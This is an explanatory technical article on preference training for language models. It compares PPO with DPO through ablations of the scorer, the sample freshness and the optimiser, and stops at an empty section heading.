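# Reward model or fresh samples: what ablations show about PPO's advantage over DPO

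## Learning from preference pairs with and without a separate reward model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model to produce responses that people, or an AI judge standing in for them, prefer. It follows pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model. During this stage, the literature calls the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

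Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) have shaped this stage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) tested PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on simulated robots and Atari games years before it became the standard tool for language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derived DPO, an alternative that needs less compute, from the same objective. Published comparisons tend to favour PPO, usually by a modest margin.

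PPO and DPO can both start from the same preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, with a label marking the better one as chosen ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). For example, given the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", one response explains that starch recrystallises quickly in the cold, the other attributes it to dry air, and a rater chooses the starch answer. Real datasets hold thousands of such pairs. UltraFeedback, a popular one with labels from GPT-4, holds about 61,000.

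### The route through a reward model

The older route uses the pair to train a second network, the explicit reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually make it from the SFT model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number. The label gives only an order, though, and no rater ever wrote down what number the starch answer deserves. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, gets from orders to numbers by assuming that the chance of preferring one response depends on the gap between the two scores:

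$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of that probability averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the network gives the starch answer 1.3 and the dry-air answer 0.3, the model's probability for the rater's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

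The next step is to find a policy whose responses score well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

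Ordinary gradient descent cannot push this objective back through the act of sampling discrete words, which is why reinforcement learning comes in. For language models, PPO runs a loop:

1. Sample. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. These are on-policy samples.
2. Score. The reward model gives each finished response one number.
3. Update. The algorithm makes tokens that led to better-than-expected results more probable and the others less probable. Then it goes back to step 1 with the changed policy.

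"Better than expected" needs an expectation, so PPO trains yet another network, the value model, to predict from a half-finished response how much reward is still to come. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, describe the bookkeeping: the reward model's score lands on the last token, every token carries its own share of the KL penalty, and the difference between the actual return and the value model's prediction is the token's advantage $A_t$. PPO then maximises

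$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the samples. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an update gains nothing from making a good token more than 20% likelier than it was at sampling time. The clipping matters a good deal when the algorithm takes several steps on one batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Readers who go to the appendix of Ivison and colleagues will find the reference model in the denominator of $\rho_t$. The original has the old policy, and the argument for small steps only works that way.

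Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a successor to PPO, keeps the same loop of sampling, scoring and updating but drops the value model. It samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as widely used.

### The route without one

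DPO begins with the observation that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Write the KL term out as an average over the policy's own responses, and the whole objective turns into (minus) the distance between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a constant. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

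In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

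The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and what remains of the reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the implicit reward. It takes the place of the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry loss, which thereby becomes a loss on the policy:

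$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO fits a reward model in the sense that any DPO-trained policy, together with its reference model, can score a response. Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people often misunderstand this.

Here is the bread example with invented log-probabilities, some way into training, with $\beta = 0.1$:

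| Response | Log-probability under reference | Log-probability under policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starch (chosen) | −45 | −43 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Dry air (rejected) | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The implicit reward margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, the DPO loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. This is lower than the loss at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

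The policy in this table is still about seven times as likely to produce the dry-air answer as the starch answer ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The implicit reward measures how far each probability has moved relative to the reference, so a policy can rank a pair correctly by that measure while generating the worse answer more often. The loss also depends only on the size of the margin. If the two log-probabilities had moved to −46 and −44, both responses would have become less likely, but the margin and the loss would be the same. Lambert reports that DPO lowers both probabilities in practice, and that some researchers suspect the freed probability goes to text outside the dataset, though nobody has established the practical effect.

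The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the negative margin. The weight is 0.38 here and 0.5 at the start of training, and it approaches 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected response. The margin scales with $\beta$. Ivison and colleagues chose 0.01 after a search, which would shrink the margin in the table to 0.05.

DPO in this form is offline training, meaning the responses exist before training begins and stay the same throughout. This saves a lot of time. For a 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues needed about nine hours for DPO and three days for PPO, plus roughly ten hours to train PPO's reward model. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

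### Fresh samples need a scorer

A weakness of offline training is that the policy never gets feedback on its own responses. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two mismatches between the dataset's responses and the policy's. The dataset's responses often come from another model, so they differ from what the policy would write even at the start of training. The policy then changes during training, which widens the difference.

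Online DPO is the natural repair, and as a procedure it is short:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy, or from a recent copy.
2. Score them.
3. Pair the best with the worst, as chosen and rejected.
4. Apply the DPO loss to that pair, update the policy, and repeat.

Guo and colleagues sample only two responses, so they don't have to choose which ones to pair. They treat the sampled text as fixed data when computing the gradient, so the update is the ordinary DPO update. Lanchantin and colleagues sample more responses and pair the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For maths problems, where a program checks the final answer, they pick one correct and one incorrect response at random, and skip the prompt when all the responses are right or all are wrong. They also vary how often the copy that generates responses receives the policy's latest weights, which happens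 every $s$ updates. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline at $s = \infty$, and they call the values between (5, 10 and 100 in their runs) semi-online.

Step 2 is the first obstacle to a clean experiment. A pair in a dataset is labelled because a person or a model has already compared the two responses, but no one has yet judged a response that the policy has just produced. Guo and colleagues judge that having people label fresh pairs throughout training would be prohibitively expensive. Online training therefore always needs a scorer that can evaluate responses as the policy produces them: an explicit reward model, a stronger language model, an answer checker, or the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy.

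Online DPO can work without a separate reward model, as Guo and colleagues correctly point out. But their scorer is PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the PaLM 2-XS policy it labels for. Some of the policy's gains could come from information in the larger model's labels that was not in the original preference pairs. An explicit reward model trained on those pairs has a different weakness, because it was trained on the dataset's responses but must grade the policy's. The scorer therefore still has the mismatch that online training removes for the policy.

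### Best-of-N and distance travelled

Best-of-N sampling can test a scorer without training a policy. The SFT model generates $N$ responses and the scorer picks the one to keep. Ivison and colleagues compare reward models this way with $N = 16$, giving every reward model the same sixteen responses so that only the scores differ.

Best-of-N still changes the distribution of outputs, as PPO and DPO do, and researchers measure the size of the change with the KL divergence that already appeared in the penalty:

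$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence from the reference is zero when the policy has not moved. A value of 5 nats means that the policy's own responses are typically about 150 times likelier under the policy than under the reference. For best-of-N, the literature long used the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 nats at $N = 16$ and 5.9 at $N = 1000$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ however large $N$ gets. The formula is close when the $N$ samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is a fair assumption for long answers but not for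 yes-or-no questions.

How far a policy moves from its starting point matters because no learned scorer is perfect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model (the gold scorer) in place of true human preferences, trained smaller reward models (the proxies) on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As the policy moved further away, the gold score first rose and then fell. This fall is overoptimization, in which further gains on the proxy lower true quality. A comparison between two methods can therefore depend on where along this curve each one stopped.

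*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares methods at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. This is sensible, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advised against using KL to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. A policy can move far from the SFT model in ways unrelated to quality. Tang and colleagues keep the loss function the same and vary only where the responses come from, which weakens this objection but doesn't fully remove it.

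### Three differences at once

| Method | Scorer | Samples | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Existing labels on the pairs | Fixed, collected beforehand | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | Reward model, language model or answer checker | Current or recent policy | DPO loss |
| PPO | Explicit reward model | Current policy | Clipped policy gradient with a value model |

The first and last rows differ in every column. Online DPO falls between them, but moving to it from DPO still changes two things at once, because fresh samples need a scorer. The opposite experiment, running PPO on a fixed set of responses, is hard because PPO is designed to learn from its own samples. Tang and colleagues avoid PPO's loss for this reason.

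PPO's advantage over DPO is puzzling because its reward model usually learns from the same preference pairs that DPO trains on. In a video game, fresh attempts unsurprisingly help because the game gives each one a true score. Here, a network trained only on the original pairs scores the fresh responses, so they add no new human judgement. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the two methods can reach the same solution. When PPO beats DPO on a benchmark, the cause could therefore be the separate reward model, the fresh samples, the optimiser, or some combination, and the benchmark result alone cannot distinguish between them.

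## How large PPO's advantage is and what changes along with it

In 2024 Ivison and colleagues measured PPO's advantage over DPO by training the same model, TÜLU 2 13B (a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2), with each method on five preference datasets. The preference labels come from votes on web posts for StackExchange, from people for Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and from AI models for Nectar and UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they ran DPO directly on the pairs and ran PPO against a 13B reward model trained on the same pairs. They cut the larger datasets to the size of UltraFeedback, 60,908 pairs, but Chatbot Arena had only 20,465. They tested every policy on 11 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks into six skills, and averaged the skill scores.

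| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO | Coding | Safety | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +6.6 | −0.7 | +5.4 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
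| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −2.5 |

PPO came out ahead on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Factuality and instruction following barely moved (−0.1 and +0.1).

PPO improved coding over DPO on all five datasets, but its average safety gain comes from Chatbot Arena alone. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other, with PPO ahead on StackExchange and behind on the other three. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar, where PPO also lost 8 points of truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem, which may explain the reasoning scores.

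They report the overall gain as significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. A paired t-test on the five gains in the table gives $t = 3.0$, narrowly above the threshold of 2.78. This test has only five observations, and each score comes from one run.

The choice of dataset affects scores far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 datasets, scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The two Chatbot Arena datasets widen that range because of their effect on safety. Without them, scores still range from 56.2 to 61.0, a spread about seven times PPO's average gain. Picking the chosen responses in UltraFeedback by GPT-4's average rating over separate aspects, rather than its overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as PPO gained on average.

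### From 56.8 to 62.8 on UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback gave the best results, and the scores there form a chain.

| Model | Average | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | | |
| DPO | 61.0 | +4.2 | Preference labels and DPO training |
| PPO, 13B reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 | Scorer, samples, optimiser and several settings |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 | Size of the reward model, KL penalty |

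The first step, which adds about 61,000 judgements by GPT-4, brings most of the gain. Lambert, a co-author, breaks the gain down further in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. DPO on HH-RLHF gained 1.3 points over the SFT model, and switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, more than twice the gain from PPO.

The second step adds no labels, but it changes the scorer, the samples, the optimiser and some settings all at once. DPO made three passes over the data at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, while PPO made one pass at $1 \times 10^{-6}$. PPO also gave a large negative reward, such as −10, to any response that hit the length limit. This teaches the policy to finish its answers, and the preference pairs contain no equivalent rule. Any of these changes could account for part of the 1.2 points.

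The third step replaces the 13B reward model with a 70B one and keeps the labels, prompts and algorithm the same. Ivison and colleagues also lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, because a lower value helped in their pilot runs with the 70B reward model but not in those with the 13B one. The larger reward model also starts from a 70B language model, so it may contain information from pretraining that is in neither the labels nor the 13B model.

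### A half-point discrepancy

The same paper's appendix reports a second average for the 13B setup, 61.7 instead of 62.2, as the baseline in a test of faster ways to generate PPO's samples. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It could come from a second training run or only from a second evaluation, since the coding benchmarks use randomly sampled answers. Using 61.7 shrinks PPO's gain over DPO from 1.2 points to 0.7. The 0.5-point difference between the two scores is also nearly as large as the whole gain from the 70B reward model.

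Two scores give only a rough estimate of noise. Their gap of 0.5 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 for one run, and about 0.5 for the difference between one DPO run and one PPO run. The 1.2-point step is a bit more than twice that noise, and the 0.6-point step is about the same size as it. The five gains in the first table also have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about what noise would produce if the true gain were the same in all five. They therefore don't show that PPO helps more on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF.

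The average gain is more robust than the individual steps. Using 61.7 in the first table lowers the mean gain to 0.6, but $t$ stays at about 3.1 because the five gains are then closer together. PPO probably had a small real advantage in this setup. Single comparisons that differ by half a point are less reliable evidence, and they make up much of the literature on this question.

Repeated runs would show how large the noise is, but they are rare and easy to get wrong. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models and found that a software bug had made most runs identical regardless of random seed. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, three corrected DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while five runs in a separate sweep had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These figures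 do not transfer directly to Ivison and colleagues' scores, which are averages over 11 benchmarks and so less noisy than scores on a single benchmark.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B. The SFT model averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. They write that DPO did better than PPO here, which looks like a slip, because the skill scores in their table are consistent with these averages. The 0.8-point gain over DPO with the 8B reward model comes entirely from instruction following (+5.6), a skill that hardly changed on Llama 2. Lambert wrote at the time that the team had not had the same success with PPO on other base models as on Llama 2.

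### A grid of scorer, samples and optimiser

Three factors separate DPO from PPO, and each has a few possible settings.

The scorer can be the original labels, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, an explicit reward model, or a gold scorer. A program that checks maths answers counts as a gold scorer because it applies the same test as the benchmark.

The samples can be a fixed set that comes with the dataset, one fresh batch that the starting policy generates before training, or a continuous stream that the current policy generates throughout training. The semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues lie between the last two.

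The optimiser is either DPO-type, which learns from the difference between responses to the same prompt, or PPO-type, which raises the probability of responses that score higher than expected. GRPO counts as PPO-type.

| Method | Scorer | Samples | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original labels | Fixed | DPO-type |
| Offline training on reward-model scores | Explicit reward model | Fixed | DPO-type |
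| DPO on one new batch | Explicit reward model | One fresh batch | DPO-type |
| Online DPO | Explicit reward model | Continuous | DPO-type |
| PPO | Explicit reward model | Continuous | PPO-type |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single factor, so four experiments would be enough to go from offline DPO to PPO one change at a time. Most published comparisons skip rows. They compare offline DPO with online DPO or PPO, which changes two or three factors at once. Replacing the explicit reward model in any of the lower rows with a gold scorer or an implicit reward gives more one-factor comparisons.

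The second row is the least familiar. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a family of losses that contains it. One member, Distill DPO, keeps the dataset's responses but fits the policy to the reward model's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) - \eta\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)^2\Big]$$

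Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\eta$ sets the scale. In the bread example, the reward model scored the two answers 1.3 and 0.3, and the policy's implicit margin was 0.5. With $\eta = 1$, the target margin is 1.0, the loss is 0.25, and the policy stops changing once its margin reaches 1.0. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling however wide the margin gets. Sun and colleagues show that DPO corresponds to an infinite target margin. In this row, the reward model therefore supplies a finite target based on how much better one answer is, while the label only records which is better. This changes the form of the loss as well as the scorer. An experimenter can avoid this by using the reward model only to relabel each pair as chosen and rejected, then applying the usual DPO loss.

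The second and third rows use the same reward model, but in the third it scores the policy's responses and may be less accurate on them.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) illustrates the step from the third row to the fourth. It trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy on a summarisation task. In every round the policy generated two summaries per prompt, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled the better one. The control policy trained for five epochs on the first round's summaries. A different model, GPT-5-mini, judged the results, and the policy that kept sampling clearly won. The reward model can't explain the difference because it labelled the training data for both policies.

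The evidence mostly supports treating all DPO-type losses as one setting, though doing so is a simplification. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026) reports that the exact score inside the loss matters less than whether the method compares two answers directly or rates each one separately. Li tested 19 alternatives to the DPO loss on GSM8K, and none was significantly better. But the test was weak, since even the best alternative's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO is an exception to the pattern, ranking last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion.

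### What else has to stay equal

An experiment that changes one factor in the grid can still mislead if something outside the grid changes with it.

The first thing that often changes along with the algorithm is the labelled data. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same preference pairs, but many later experiments use a ready-made reward model trained on other data, which leaves offline DPO with less information. *DDO-RM* (2026), which presents a method that relies on a reward model, acknowledges that its own benchmark against DPO has this imbalance. As a fair test, it proposes comparing the method with PPO, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

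The starting checkpoint can change which method ranks higher. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports how often policies trained on HH-RLHF beat the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties. When a Qwen model was trained directly from that instruction-tuned checkpoint, DPO won 46.9% of the time and an objective called "direct reward" won 72.4%. When training started after a further SFT stage, DPO won 82.0% and direct reward won 73.8%. On a Gemma model, direct reward had the higher win rate from both starting points.

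Differences in training length and tuning effort can outweigh PPO's advantage over DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a successor to TÜLU 2, lists several runs of a length-normalised version of DPO on UltraFeedback, with average scores from 46.8 to 57.3. Two of these runs differ only in the number of passes over the data. The run with three passes averaged 53.4, and the run with one pass averaged 57.3. That difference is more than three times PPO's gain over DPO on the same dataset. Ivison and colleagues searched the settings of both methods, but only in pilot runs on two of the five datasets. They also did not match the number of gradient steps between their DPO and PPO runs, which would be a further control.

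A comparison should also match, or at least report, how far each model moves from the reference model. In theory the $\beta$ in DPO and the $\beta$ in PPO's KL penalty are the same quantity, but Ivison and colleagues' tuned values were 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, so the two methods were set to different trade-offs between reward and KL. Gao and colleagues' warning about using KL as a measure still applies, but reporting it would at least show whether the better model had simply moved further from the reference.

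Finally, the judge should be unrelated to the reward model. PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 picks the better of two responses. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4, so a policy that optimises harder against a reward model trained on them may just be learning GPT-4's preferences. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO for three passes with the 70B reward model, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose throughout, but scores peaked after one pass on GSM8K and after half a pass on a benchmark of checkable instructions.

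### Newer comparisons

PPO's advantage over DPO has not held as a general rule, and it peaked in 2024. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found PPO ahead of DPO in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. They attributed PPO's strength to large batches, advantage normalisation and a slowly updated reference model. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses and a reward model labels them. According to *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025), which reanalyses these results, iterative DPO closed much of the gap, but PPO kept a large lead on competitive programming. Around the same time as the 2024 study, Lambert heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5%, but was not told on which evaluations.

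*Tulu 3*, later in 2024, is the closest to a replication, because its team overlapped with Ivison's and reused the same PPO settings. On UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model that scored 55.7, DPO reached 55.2 and two PPO runs reached 54.5 and 55.5. Length-normalised DPO did best, at 57.3. In a second comparison, with a newer preference mix and the same prompts for both methods, PPO again finished slightly below DPO. It took about 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one for DPO. The advantage that Ivison's team had found for PPO on equal data did not reappear on the better base model, though the *Tulu 3* team had trained the reward model only once and thought more tuning might help PPO.

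In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, giving each the same computing budget and trying three values for each of three settings. Their DPO is online, so it differs from PPO mainly in the optimiser. The policy and the learned reward model were both Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter judge compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. DPO beat the SFT model in 69% of comparisons on both summarisation and dialogue, and PPO did so in 58% and 59%. With 200 prompts, a gap of 10 or 11 points is a little over two standard errors, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The search for PPO covered learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature but not batch size, which Xu and colleagues found important, so the algorithms may not have been equally well tuned despite their equal budgets.

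Two comparisons from 2026 use maths problems with checkable answers and no learned reward model. Li built DPO's pairs from the model's own answers and compared it with a form of GRPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0 on GSM8K and DPO 49.1, but DPO was a weak baseline, since plain fine-tuning on the reference answers reached 54.4. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the 1.5B models were nearly tied at 26.6 and 26.5. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm mostly affected how reliably the models formatted their answers. Li did not run GRPO on the 3B and 7B models.

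In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), DPO scored 94.2% on GSM8K and online GRPO scored 93.7%, but their starting model already scored 94.0%, so neither had much room to improve. On the 30 harder problems of AIME 2026, GRPO solved six (20.0%) and DPO solved four (13.3%).

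## The case that fresh samples produce the gain

The best evidence that fresh samples produce the gain comes from a 2024 study at Google DeepMind, in which Tang and colleagues gave their online and offline runs the same loss. The loss is identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that pulls the implicit reward margin of every pair towards one half:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

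The bread example had a margin of exactly 0.5, so its IPO loss would be zero, and a wider margin would raise the loss again. (In the paper's main text the target grows with $\beta$, which would make a larger $\beta$ weaken the regularisation. The version here follows the appendix.)

The rest of the design borrows the gold and proxy scorers of Gao and colleagues:

1. An 11-billion-parameter gold scorer learns from the original labels of a preference dataset.
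2. The gold scorer relabels every pair, and its labels count as the truth from then on.
3. The offline policy trains directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For the online run, a proxy scorer learns from the same relabelled pairs. The policy then samples two responses to each prompt, the proxy picks the better one, and the policy trains on the result.

The policies and proxies each had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues used four datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers. The gold scorer compared every policy with a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

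Both the online and offline runs eventually overoptimized. At equal KL divergence the online runs generally won more often, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large on summarisation and helpfulness and smaller on the other two. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, though earlier work had tuned that configuration extensively on summarisation.

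The online policy did better than the offline policy, even though the labels should have favoured the offline one. The offline policy trained on gold labels, and the gold scorer also scored the results. The online policy trained only on the proxy's imperfect predictions of those labels. A run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step used 128,000 such predictions and no new gold labels.

The SFT model had also trained on both responses in every pair, so the offline runs started with a dataset that resembled the policy's own outputs, an advantage that offline training often lacks. Most of the gap must therefore have developed later, as the policy changed while the dataset stayed fixed.

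### Replaying the online run out of order

An online run produces a wider range of responses than the original dataset contains, and that alone might explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run with the proxy's label. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the policy starts from the same SFT model and sees the same batches. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, again with several settings. This worked little better than ordinary offline training.

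The shuffled run is the most informative test in the study because it used the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, and differed only in when the policy saw them. Neither a wider range of responses nor some hidden benefit in the proxy's labels can explain the gap, since either would have helped the shuffled run too. The shuffled run did worse because its responses didn't match the policy's current behaviour.

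When Tang and colleagues gradually increased the amount of shuffling, performance held steady for a while before it dropped. Samples from a slightly older policy therefore seem to work about as well as samples from the current one.

Chat Arena was an exception because the shuffled run there came close to the online run. The content of the data therefore mattered more than its timing. Shuffling does not remove the need for an online run, because the shuffled data comes from a completed one.

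### Stronger responses, true labels

Shuffling moves some of the weak responses from early in the online run to late in training, so poor responses may have been holding the offline policies back. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the gold scorer. An offline policy trained on these pairs for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the SFT model.

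This result contradicts the standard theory of IPO, which predicts that the trained policy will improve on the policy that generated the data. Instead, the trained policy performed far worse. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response, while the final policy generates only a narrow range of them.

Two further datasets helped to locate the problem. All the pairs in this table have gold labels.

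| Sources of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the SFT model against itself | Baseline |
| SFT model and the policy after 800 online steps | Roughly level with the baseline |
| Policies after 800 and 4,000 online steps | Worse than the baseline |
| Policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Slightly better than the SFT model |

Training worked when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model or something close to it. A larger quality gap between the two responses did not help by itself. One possible explanation is that a label on two responses the policy would never generate provides little information about the ones it does. A pair that includes the SFT model's own response resembles the start of an online run and supports one solid step of improvement.

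### A simpler loss and larger policies

IPO shares DPO's quirk of sometimes making both responses less likely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments the probability of the winning responses fell most in the offline runs. If that quirk caused the gap, a loss without it should close the gap. They tried Best-of-2, which ignores the losing response and trains the policy to imitate the winner:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

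Online training kept its lead on two of the three datasets in this test. On the third, Chat Arena, offline training did about as well, or slightly better at high KL divergence. So the pairwise form of the loss doesn't fully explain the lead. Accuracy at ranking pairs doesn't fully explain it either, because the offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs better than the online policies did but still wrote worse responses.

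But the Best-of-2 result also weakens the conclusion from the replay test. With this loss, shuffled online data nearly matched online training, so most of the gap came from the range of responses and very little from their timing. How much stale samples hurt evidently depends on the loss. A plausible reason is that an old winning response is still a good example to copy, whereas IPO also tries to lower the probability of an old losing response, which the policy may have stopped generating long ago.

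The last test used larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and kept the same proxy scorer. As the policies grew, the gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly. The gap between online training and shuffled replay shrank much faster on two of the three datasets, while the Chat Arena results were unclear. Larger policies seem better able to learn from out-of-order data, although the larger runs also used smaller batches and fewer steps to save compute. It is unknown whether the remaining gap would close in policies above 11 billion parameters.

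### When the best responses are rare

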